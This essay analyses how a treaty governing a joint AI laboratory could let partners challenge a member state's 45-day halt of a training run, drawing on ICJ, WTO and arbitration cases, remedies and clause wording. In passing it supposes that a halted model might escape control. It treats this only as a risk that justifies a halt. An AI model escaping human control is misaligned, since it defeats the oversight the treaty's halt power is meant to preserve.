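A clause in the treaty itself is much more reliable. Macedonia could sue Greece at the International Court of Justice because their accord gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the accord's "interpretation or implementation", except the dispute over Macedonia's name. Greece objected that a ruling would interfere with the talks about the name. The Court replied that the two states would not have put the duty to negotiate and the jurisdiction clause in the same agreement if they had thought them incompatible. An AI treaty could likewise require members to discuss a suspected danger without preventing them from going to a tribunal.

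MacAskill modelled his project on Intelsat but left out its dispute procedure. Intelsat's 1971 agreement sent legal disputes between members to arbitration if the members could not settle them within a reasonable time, according to the text of *Article XVIII* on the Japanese space agency's website. Intelsat itself could also bring a case against a member, whereas only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice.

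The procedure in JAXA's *Annex C* would suit A's partners. Three arbitrators sat in private, so a state had less reason to withhold secret material, and they could require any member to hand over information they needed. If a member refused to present its case, the arbitrators could still rule against it if satisfied that the claim was well founded. They applied "generally accepted principles of law" as well as the agreement, which would let the partners plead good faith even if the treaty did not mention it.

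The procedure's weakness was that the tribunal could take up to 100 days to form, and nobody else could issue interim orders under the annex in the meantime. The responding state had 60 days to choose an arbitrator, the first two arbitrators then had 30 days to agree on a president, and if they failed, the chairman of a standing panel had 10 days to pick one. The UN law of the sea convention lets its own standing tribunal issue interim orders while the parties appoint their arbitrators. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy that rule.

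A jurisdiction clause for a joint AI project would also have to prevent members from opting out. The United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 on condition that no case against it could go to the International Court of Justice without its specific consent. In October 2018, when the Court made an interim order in a case Iran had brought under the two countries' 1955 friendship treaty, the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The pending case continued, but the treaty would no longer provide a basis for future ones. If the United States accepted such a clause, it would be departing from forty years of practice.

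### What draft AI agreements provide

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a draft treaty with a more developed procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a stop to developing AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty would limit AI and has no joint laboratory, so no member needs a power to halt a shared run. The nearest equivalent is a "Protective Action", in which a state may sabotage, seize or bomb another state's hardware on credible evidence that the other state is building superintelligence in breach of the limits.

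A member with a complaint, including one about a misused Protective Action, notifies the state concerned. That state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation, and they think even five may be too many. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the treaty's Executive Council to rule. The council can impose extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action against it.

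A five-day deadline would suit a halt well, since the partners could have A's explanation by day 85 of the run. The draft also contains controls that A's clause lacks. A state that takes a Protective Action must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the power as a pretext for aims such as regime change, and the council reviews afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

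But the council is a political body. Its first members would be the United States and China, and the dispute article doesn't require an accused member to stand aside or set a deadline for the council. According to the commentary, states are encouraged to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but the article gives the Court no jurisdiction. A complaint against either country might therefore produce an explanation within a week but never a ruling.

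Finke expects little from courts. In his analysis, a state would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect its reputation, and the usual responses to a breach would be sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. He leaves aside what should happen if the other members consider a withdrawal improper, a question close to the one A's halt raises for its partners.

### Consent after the dispute, advisory opinions and the WTO

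Without a clause or matching declarations, the partners can still ask A to agree to a tribunal for this one dispute. States occasionally agree, as France did in the Borrel case more than six months after Djibouti had filed it. The judges then declined to consider arrest warrants that fell outside France's consent. A government that sincerely believed the project was dangerous might accept private arbitration to show that it had acted in good faith, particularly if its partners supplied its chips.

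An advisory opinion does not require A's consent. The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice any legal question, but individual states cannot, so the partners would need a majority of the Assembly to support a request about a dispute among ten governments. The opinion would not bind A, and the Court might decline to give one if the question were merely a way to bring the dispute before it without A's consent. The process would also be slow. The Assembly asked about states' duties on climate change on 29 March 2023 and received a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, according to *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025) from the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore.

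The World Trade Organization could help only if A used trade measures to halt the project, such as stopping chip exports to its partners. All WTO members are subject to its panels, but its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing state can therefore keep a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did over its steel tariffs. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Australia and others created a substitute, in which arbitrators hear appeals between participating states and aim to finish within 90 days, but the United States has not joined. WTO rulings require a state to change a measure in future and do not normally make it pay for past losses, so they would not help A's partners if the halt was already over.

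### From filing to judgment

The cases in which A's partners would find most of their law took between two and almost seven years.

| Case | Started | Decided | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *US–Shrimp*, including the appeal | October 1996 | October 1998 | 2 years |
| *Djibouti v. France* | January 2006 | June 2008 | 2 years 5 months |
| Interim Accord case | November 2008 | December 2011 | Just over 3 years |
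| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | May 2010 | March 2014 | 3 years 10 months |
| Chagos arbitration | December 2010 | March 2015 | 4 years 3 months |
| *Equatorial Guinea v. France* | June 2016 | December 2020 | 4 years 6 months |
| *Certain Iranian Assets* | June 2016 | March 2023 | 6 years 9 months |

Only an interim order could come while the halt still mattered, because even at the fastest of these speeds, a case that began on day 80 of the run would end almost two years after the run itself. By then the project might have trained several larger models, and the one A had stopped might no longer be of interest.

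### Provisional measures

The International Court of Justice's fastest order for provisional measures took a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The Court made the order on 3 March, and Arizona executed him that day. In its 2001 judgment the Court held that its provisional measures are legally binding, which had previously been in doubt. Orders in more complicated disputes usually take several weeks. In 2022 Ukraine waited 18 days for an order that Russia suspend its invasion, and Russia ignored the order. South Africa waited 28 days for an order against Israel in January 2024.

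Before it orders provisional measures, the Court must be satisfied that it probably has jurisdiction and that the rights the applicant claims are plausible. The measures requested must protect those rights, and there must be an urgent risk of irreparable harm to them before the final judgment. The first two conditions are not demanding. Ukraine met them in 2022 with a claim under the Genocide Convention that the Court dismissed two years later. A's partners might meet them by pointing to a jurisdiction clause and A's promise to help complete approved runs. The words "if it considers" would give A an argument, but a demand for money would make the claim of abuse plausible.

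Irreparable harm is harder to show. The idle chips cost the project money, but courts generally consider financial losses reparable. The partners might argue that a rival outside the project was about to overtake them, but they would have to connect that to a right under the treaty, which promises them a completed run, not a lead. Their best evidence would be that the delay might prevent the run from ever being finished, for example because A was about to wipe the saved copies of the half-trained model or the engineers were leaving for other jobs.

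Even then, the tribunal would probably not order training to resume. Such an order would give the partners almost everything they could win at the end of the case, and in 1927 the Permanent Court refused a German request for an interim payment from Poland largely for that reason. If A is right and the model escapes control, the order could also lead to harm that no later judgment can repair. If A is wrong, the delay will mostly have cost money. Judges who cannot assess the science tend to prefer the error that can be corrected later. In 1999 the law of the sea tribunal said it could not settle a disagreement about stocks of southern bluefin tuna, called for "prudence and caution", and told Japan, Australia and New Zealand to keep to their agreed catches.

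On this reasoning, the more catastrophic the danger a state claims, the less likely a tribunal is to issue an interim order against it, even if the state made the danger up. A tribunal can reduce that advantage by having someone examine the claim. In 2003, Malaysia complained to the law of the sea tribunal that Singapore's land reclamation was damaging the waters between them. Thirty-three days after Malaysia requested an interim order, the tribunal did not stop the work but ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts and told Singapore not to cause irreparable harm in the meantime. The experts reported, and the governments settled in 2005.

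A similar order would suit a halt. The tribunal could order A to preserve every copy of the model, show its evidence to independent engineers in confidence, and say which test result would end the halt. It could also order the other nine not to restart the run elsewhere while the engineers worked. If the engineers found no danger, A would have to explain any longer halt to judges who already had their report. An order on day 113 would still leave the engineers only twelve days before a 45-day halt expired.

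### Remedies once the halt has ended

A state that breaks international law must repair the consequences. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001 in articles that courts regularly apply.

The first duty is cessation, which means stopping a continuing breach. On day 100 the partners would want an order to lift the halt. By day 126 there would be no breach left to stop, unless A was still breaking a connected promise, such as one to share the test results that had alarmed it.

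Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, as far as this is possible and not wholly disproportionate. A could return data it had removed or restore its partners' access to the model, but it could not restore the 45 days lost. The closest substitute would be giving the project 45 days of computing on A's own chips, though a tribunal might regard that as a form of compensation and leave the members to agree on it.

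Compensation covers financial loss, including any lost profits the claimant can prove, and is the remedy that best fits a halt that has ended. The partners can easily document the cost of idle chips, staff and power. They must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between A's breach and that cost, which is difficult in a case about a halt.

Part of the stoppage may have been lawful. If a real warning sign justified ten days, the partners can recover only for the days after that, and the tribunal has to decide when the justification ran out. Their claim is weaker still if A had good grounds to stop and its only breach was failing to give the reasons the treaty required. The chips would have stood idle anyway, so the breach caused none of the loss. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but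 it awarded Bosnia no money because nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the genocide.

Profits lost through a late release would be even more speculative. They would depend on whether the finished model would have worked, when the members would have voted to deploy it and what competitors would have done. A would also ask why the project had not rented out its idle chips, and the Court accepted in the Danube case that a state cannot recover for losses it could have avoided. The Court's awards are often far below the claims. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million from Nicaragua for damage to a wetland, and the Court awarded it $379,000 in 2018. The Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed more than $11 billion from Uganda for an invasion and occupation, and the Court awarded it $325 million in 2022.

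Satisfaction is a remedy for injury that money does not repair. It can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an apology or, most often, the court's own declaration of the breach. Djibouti and Macedonia obtained only a declaration. Satisfaction also suits a halt that is over, because it requires no proof of loss and A's partners could cite the ruling if A tried to halt the project again.

Guarantees of non-repetition also concern future conduct, and courts rarely grant them. The Court refused Macedonia's request for an order against future objections. It went further than usual in *LaGrand*, where it accepted an American programme to inform arrested foreigners of their rights as meeting Germany's request for an assurance. It added that if the United States failed again in cases with severe penalties, an apology would not be enough and the United States would have to review the conviction. A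 tribunal could similarly require A to review any future halt within days if A again gave no reasons. It could not remove the halt power, which all ten members wrote into the treaty.

The tribunal could not enforce its own judgment. A state that wins at the International Court of Justice may turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so after winning its 1986 case against the United States, which vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. A project's members could do better by writing consequences for noncompliance into their treaty, such as suspending a state's halt power or withholding its share of profits until it complies.

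### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The dispute over the UN's sanctions on Iran shows what happens when states contest such a power and no tribunal can rule on it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, let any participating state notify the Council of what it "believes" to be a serious failure to carry out the deal. Under this mechanism, known as the snapback, the sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a permanent member could veto that vote, Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China could each restore the sanctions alone while they belonged to the deal.

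The United States tried first, in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but claimed that it was still a participant under the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the UN continued as before.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process on 28 August 2025, accusing Iran of breaking the deal, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Russia objected that the snapback had no legal, political or procedural grounds and that the three governments were themselves "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a proposal to extend the relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and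 two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The complaint about the three governments' own conduct had some substance. They had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023, and defended this as a response to Iran's breaches. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice recognised the principle that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. Prothom Alo's *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails* (2025) reports that Iran called the move "legally void" and that Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

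The Europeans had a strong case on the facts. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, and the UN's nuclear inspectors reported a stock of 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The three governments had also offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The demands about inspectors and uranium were clearly connected with the purpose of the power to reimpose sanctions, which is the test the Court used for UN membership in 1948. The demand for talks with Washington, which had left the deal, is harder to connect with that purpose. A tribunal could have ruled on these questions, but the deal provided only for negotiations and a non-binding opinion from a three-member panel.

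The two sides have since acted on different readings of the law. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed the Iranian nuclear file from the Council's agenda (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The snapback revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them, but the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Council, and Russia and China opposed a Western push to get the committee working (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Eight days later they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts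 to keep monitoring*, 2026). Eleven members had voted for it. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility is a monitoring team made up of France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

Sanctions depend on other governments to apply them, so Russia and China could weaken the snapback by refusing to recognise it. A's partners could not weaken a shutdown this way, because a kill switch stops the chips whether or not anyone else accepts that the order was lawful. They could respond only afterwards, by withholding money, chips or cooperation from A.

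## Four versions of one halt, judged under five clauses

No tribunal has ruled on a halt to an AI project, so every verdict on State A's halt rests on analogy, mostly with cases about criminal files, whales and trade. To isolate the effects of A's motives and the halt clause's wording, suppose that the treaty has a jurisdiction clause and that A's nine partners have sued under it. In all four versions, they argue that A broke its promise to cooperate in completing every approved run when it stopped one for 45 days. A's only excuse is the halt clause, which includes the words "if it considers".

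### An honest mistake

In the first version, A's government sincerely but wrongly believed that the run was dangerous. None of the forms of abuse fits this well. A used its power for safety, so it did not misuse that power, and it had a reason, so it did not act arbitrarily. The partners could argue that A hindered their right to a completed run, but a tribunal would struggle to weigh their loss against the danger A feared.

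A tribunal would read what A's officials wrote at the time to see whether they described a danger of the kind the clause covers, and would ask whether a halt could plausibly avert it. Expert evidence that the model was harmless would not help the partners much, because the clause depends on what A considered, whether or not A was right. They would have to prove that A did not hold the belief or that the belief had no plausible basis. A would very likely win, by analogy with France's refusal to hand over the Borrel file and Russia's transit restrictions.

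A's position weakens as the halt goes on. In *Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua*, decided in October 2025, an American company claimed compensation after armed groups occupied its avocado farm during nationwide unrest in 2018. Nicaragua's president had ordered the police to stay in their barracks, and officials negotiated with the occupiers, the last of whom left in August 2021. Nicaragua relied on a treaty clause covering measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment*, the arbitrators asked whether Nicaragua had invoked the clause in time to put others on notice, and whether its measures were plausibly linked to its security. They accepted the defence only until the end of July 2018, when the unrest subsided, although they acknowledged continuing tension in the country.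 The commentary describes this as strict for a type of review that lawyers usually consider extremely lenient.

A's order cited danger, so its partners had notice from the first day. But suppose the model had passed every relevant test by day 100. A tribunal that followed the Nicaraguan award could hold that the clause did not cover the remaining 25 days, even if A's ministers were still sincerely worried. Confidence in that result is low because it rests on a single award in a dispute with a private investor.

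### A halt for leverage

When A stops the run to get a larger share of the profits, it misuses its power, but its partners might not need the doctrine of abuse of rights to challenge the halt. The clause allows a halt only if A considers the run dangerous. If A thought the run was safe, it had no right to halt it. A judges the danger for itself, but whether it actually considered the run dangerous is a question of fact that a tribunal can answer without settling the dispute over abuse of rights.

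The tribunal would look for evidence that A's ministers thought the run was safe, or that they cared only about the price of restarting it. The partners would probably win if they had a message in which A offered to lift the halt in return for two percentage points of profit, and A had no technical reason for changing its mind. The 1948 opinion on UN membership supports them by analogy, because it ruled out bargaining over matters unrelated to the stated conditions. Confidence is only medium, because claims of hidden purpose between states have nearly always failed, and A could say that it ordered the halt out of fear and decided to seek money only later.

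Without a demand or an incriminating document, A would very likely win. Its halt would be just as abusive, but the partners' only evidence would be the timing of the halt.

### Mixed motives

In the third version, A has seen a real warning sign and also gains commercially from the delay. Keith's approach is the least favorable to A, since he would fault a decision-maker for considering an irrelevant factor at all.

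A tribunal hearing a dispute between states would more naturally start from *Whaling*, but the words "if it considers" would soften that test to one of plausibility. It would examine the warning sign, the checks that A's engineers proposed and the time those checks needed. To win, the partners would have to show that safety did not plausibly explain the halt or some part of it. A would probably win, a conclusion drawn by analogy and held with medium confidence. A's weakest point is the length of the halt. If the checks needed ten days and A cannot account for the other 35, the partners could win on those days alone.

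### A halt in a rival's territory

If A stops the run in a rival's territory but lets an identical run continue at home, the natural complaint is that A exercised its power arbitrarily. But if both runs were dangerous, stopping one removed some of the danger, so A can answer that the halt could plausibly protect against it.

The word "unacceptable" undermines that answer, because A accepted the same danger at home. The partners would need to show that the runs matched in every respect relevant to the danger A named. They would know most of the facts about the rival's site, and they could ask the tribunal to draw inferences if A refused to disclose the rest.

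The partners would probably win (medium confidence). The halt resembles Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, which had no plausible connection to the security interest Saudi Arabia cited. The result would change if A could point to a safety-related difference, such as only the rival's data centre having lost its monitoring system.

### The twenty outcomes

The table applies five clauses to the four versions. Each entry gives the probable winner and a confidence level, both based on analogy with decided cases. "Low" confidence means that the result is only slightly more likely than not. For the leverage version, the partners are assumed to have A's written demand for money. A win for the partners may cover only some of the 45 days.

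| Halt clause | Honest mistake | Leverage | Mixed motives | Rival's run only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) A member "may halt" a run | A, high | A, low | A, high | Partners, low |
| (b) It may halt "if it considers" the run unacceptably dangerous | A, high | Partners, medium | A, medium | Partners, medium |
| (c) It may halt "if necessary" to prevent unacceptable danger | Partners, medium | Partners, high | Partners, low | Partners, medium |
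| (d) As (b), but with no arbitrary discrimination or disguised commercial advantage | A, high | Partners, high | A, low | Partners, high |
| (e) As (b), but the decision is "non-justiciable" | No ruling, high | No ruling, high | No ruling, high | No ruling, high |

#### "Considers" and "necessary"

An honest but mistaken government wins if the clause uses the word "considers" and probably loses if it uses only "necessary". Under the second wording, the tribunal decides for itself whether the danger required the halt, so the government's sincerity is no defence. The International Court of Justice judged necessity for itself in *Nicaragua v. United States* and *Oil Platforms*. Confidence in the predicted loss is only medium, because judges who could not assess the science might ask whether the halt seemed necessary on day 80, before the reassuring tests came in.

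American treaty drafters learned from those cases. Older American treaties allowed measures "necessary" for essential security, while later ones allowed measures that a state "considers necessary". *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia*, a 2024 award by arbitrators at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID), traces this change. Minutes of the talks with Colombia record an American negotiator explaining that using the newer exception "is not subject to court review".

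The stricter word also makes a leverage case much easier to prove. The partners would not have to find out what A's ministers wanted, because a halt to a safe run was unnecessary whatever its motive.

#### "May" and "if it considers"

The partners may do worse under a clause with no condition than under one that lets A judge whether the condition is met. An "if it considers" clause still makes danger the only ground for a halt. If the clause provides only that a member "may halt" a run and the partners accuse A of using a halt as leverage, A can reply that the treaty never ruled that out.

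The partners would invoke the duty of reasonableness from *Equatorial Guinea v. France*. They could also cite the International Law Commission's commentary on the Vienna Convention, which Keith relied on in 2008. Under that commentary, parties must abstain from acts calculated to frustrate a treaty's purpose. But a 45-day halt for money delays the project without frustrating it, so the partners would need to show that the power to halt existed only for safety. A preamble like the one in MacAskill's draft, which refers to "safe" AGI, would raise their chances to nearly even.

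The partners have a slightly better case under this clause when A stops only the rival's run, because the 2020 judgment held that a state must not use such a power arbitrarily even where the treaty is silent. They would not first have to show what the power was for.

#### "Disguised"

Under clause (d), the partners' confidence rises to high in the rival's case because the treaty itself would forbid the unequal treatment. They could rely on *US–Shrimp* and the later chapeau cases without having to argue that good faith implies the same rule.

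The mixed case depends on the word "disguised". A would say that it disguised nothing, because the warning sign was real and A acted on it, while the partners would say that A concealed how much it gained. WTO tribunals have left this question largely open, so the prediction that A would win is only a guess. If drafters deleted "disguised" and banned any "commercial advantage", A would lose the mixed case. It would also lose some cases in which it halted sincerely, because a sincere halt can still help a member's own companies.

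### Excluding the court and excluding good faith

The American agreements with Colombia, Peru and South Korea add that if a state invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The arbitrators in *Seda*, a case under the Colombian agreement, had to decide whether this wording left any room for good faith.

American investors were developing a hotel and apartments near Medellín when Colombia seized the land in 2016, citing its history of money laundering by organised criminals. The investors claimed more than $255 million. Colombia argued that the arbitrators had to accept its use of the exception. The United States sided with Colombia, arguing that only the two governments could check each other's good faith.

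The ICSID tribunal agreed that Colombia could decide what was necessary, but held that states must say so explicitly if they want to exclude review. As an example, it cited a 2005 agreement between India and Singapore that makes security decisions "non-justiciable" and prevents arbitrators from reviewing their merits. Colombia had accepted similar wording in a 2009 declaration with India, so it knew how to write such a clause. The tribunal therefore asked whether Colombia's seizure was plausibly connected with fighting organised crime, found that it was, and dismissed the claim.

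One could object that the award made the American sentence useless, since the arbitrators applied the same light test they would have applied without it. They were also worried about investors, who had no part in negotiating the treaty. A's partners negotiated theirs, so a tribunal might hold them more strictly to what they signed. Clause (e) in the table therefore uses the word "non-justiciable". If it used the American sentence instead, a tribunal that followed *Seda* would still rule for A in the honest and mixed cases, but the outcome in the other two would be uncertain.

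Even the word "non-justiciable" only removes a court's jurisdiction. States remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not they have accepted a court's authority to judge them, as the International Court of Justice (2006) noted when it dismissed the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda for lack of jurisdiction. In the Nicaraguan farm case, both sides and the arbitrators also agreed that a self-judging clause could not displace the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

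A leverage halt under clause (e) would therefore probably still be a breach, though no judge could declare it one. A breach can justify proportionate countermeasures, such as withholding chips that the partners had promised A. But the partners would have to decide for themselves whether A had committed a breach, and if they were wrong, their countermeasures would be unlawful.

The members could come close to excluding good faith itself. The *Seda* arbitrators accepted that states may define an exception as they like, as long as they don't violate the few peremptory rules that no treaty can override. The members could write that any of them may halt a run "for any reason, including commercial advantage". Good faith would still apply, but a halt for money would be a permitted use of the power. A clause allowing members to perform the treaty in bad faith would make less sense, because a state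 that reserves the right to keep its promises dishonestly has hardly promised anything. By analogy with these cases, clause (e) excludes the court but leaves the duty of good faith in place (medium confidence).

### What the partners could recover

Forty-five idle days at $20 million a day cost $900 million. The partners could not recover all of it from A, because A bears part of the loss as a member. If the ten members share costs equally, A has lost $90 million and the other nine have lost $810 million. If A held 52% of the project, as the United States would in MacAskill's plan, the others would have lost only $432 million, so the largest member would face the smallest claim for the same halt.

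If the first ten days of the halt were lawful, nine equal partners could together claim $630 million of the $700 million the project lost over the remaining 35 days. In the rival's case, the claim covers only the site that stood idle.

If the halt is lawful, A pays only its own share of the cost. The investors in *Seda* argued that Colombia had to compensate them even if the security exception applied, because the exception only protected the seizure from being reversed. The arbitrators rejected this. A state owes compensation for a wrongful act, and a state that has validly used the exception has not committed one. The project's members would likewise share the cost of an honest mistake, unless their treaty said otherwise.

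The partners could also claim the cost of restarting the run, including any training lost since the last saved copy of the model. They could add any penalties that A's halt caused them to owe suppliers and customers, and payments needed to keep engineers from leaving. They could prove most of these costs with invoices.

The project's lost lead over its competitors might be worth more than all the other losses together, but the partners would probably recover nothing for it. The closest analogy is the claim for damage to a whole economy in the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), which set the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its unlawful use of force. The Congo relied on an economic model of how the conflict had reduced its output. The judges thought such a model might show general trends but was not reliable enough for an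 award. They also held that an "uninterrupted chain of events" from the wrong to the loss was not a direct enough link, and that Uganda's conduct was not the only cause of what happened in the war.

A claim for lost lead time has the same weakness. Suppose the run would have finished on day 120 and a rival company released a better model on day 150. Without the halt, the project might have led the market for 30 days, or not at all if the finished model had failed its safety tests.

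The judges did not decide whether economy-wide losses can ever qualify for compensation. The case note *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v. Uganda* suggests that they could, under the principle of full reparation. That principle, from the Permanent Court's *Factory at Chorzów* case, requires a state to wipe out the consequences of its wrong as far as possible. The argument would help the partners establish that lead time can count as a loss, but they would still have to prove how much they lost and that the halt caused it. They would do better to agree on a price in advance, such as a fixed payment for each day of an unlawful halt.

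Even $810 million would be a large award for the Court, about two and a half times the $325 million that Uganda had to pay for the whole case. The judges let Uganda pay in five yearly instalments and set interest at 6% on late payments. At that rate, interest on $810 million would be $48.6 million a year. The judges declined to add separate interest for the years before the judgment because their figures already allowed for the passage of time. They left each side to pay its own legal costs.

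### Whether review deters honest halts

The main policy objection to these limits is that a government may hesitate to order a halt if it expects judges to examine it. This matters for Forethought's plan because MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during rapid AI progress could be "hugely valuable". He would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more power to stop and start its development.

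The objection has four premises. Warning signs are ambiguous and leave little time to decide. Officials consider the risk of a later ruling. Tribunals sometimes mistake honest halts for abusive ones. Halting too late can do far more harm than halting unnecessarily. If all four are true, review could make the project more dangerous even if it caught some abusive halts.

The objection's strength depends on the clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost A $1 trillion, that a halt would certainly prevent it, and that A bears a tenth of the project's costs. Without review, a halt costs A $90 million, so a government that considered only money would order the halt if it put the chance of disaster above 9 in 100,000. If there is also a 5% risk that a tribunal wrongly finds the halt a pretext and makes A pay the other $810 million, the expected cost rises to about $130 million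 and the threshold to 13 in 100,000.

The effect is much larger under clause (c). If A had to pay whenever the danger turned out to be unreal, almost any halt would cost it the full $900 million. The threshold would be about 90 in 100,000, ten times what it was without review. A government that thought the chance of disaster was 50 in 100,000 would halt the run under clause (b) but let it continue under clause (c). The figures leave out the prospect of being publicly called liars, which may worry officials more than the money.

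Defenders of review reply that the presumption of good faith protects sincere states, particularly under a self-judging clause. The recent cases give this reply some support. Colombia won outright, and Nicaragua lost part of its security defence but still defeated the claim because the arbitrators found it had responded to the occupation with sufficient care. These are only two cases, however, and neither shows how officials behaved before they acted.

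An honest government can also protect itself with little effort by explaining its decision. International Law Observer calls the duty to give reasons in the Borrel case an important safeguard, and Keith thought that such a duty disciplines the decision-maker as well as informing the other side. But the government must be able to prove that its explanation arrived. In *Djibouti v. France*, France told the International Court of Justice that it had written to Djibouti's ambassador on 31 May 2005 citing the relevant article. The ambassador denied receiving the letter, France had no proof of posting or delivery, and the judges refused to consider it. A should send its reasons to every partner on the day of the halt and keep proof of delivery.

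One objection is that the same presumption protects pretexts, because a dishonest government can also write a plausible memorandum and send it promptly. A stricter test would catch more of these governments, but it would also condemn more honest ones. Imagine 100 halts, of which 90 are honest and ten are pretexts. A light test that condemns 2% of the honest halts and 30% of the pretexts would condemn about two honest states and three dishonest ones. A strict test that condemns 20% of the honest halts and 80% of the pretexts would condemn 18 honest states and eight dishonest ones. When most halts are honest, even a fairly accurate strict test can condemn more honest states than dishonest ones.

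The objection is therefore strong against clause (c) and much weaker against clauses (b) and (d). This judgment again rests on analogy, since there are no AI halts to test it on. The rejoinder is right that light review will miss careful pretexts, but the loss in those cases is financial, and deterring a halt might do far more harm.

Drafters could reduce the conflict by making the first ten days of a halt non-justiciable, so that no minister would have to think about judges during an emergency, and applying clause (d) from the eleventh day. A cheat could then impose at most $200 million of idle cost before a tribunal could examine its reasons. The treaty would also have to limit how often a member could use the protected period, or A could order one ten-day halt after another.
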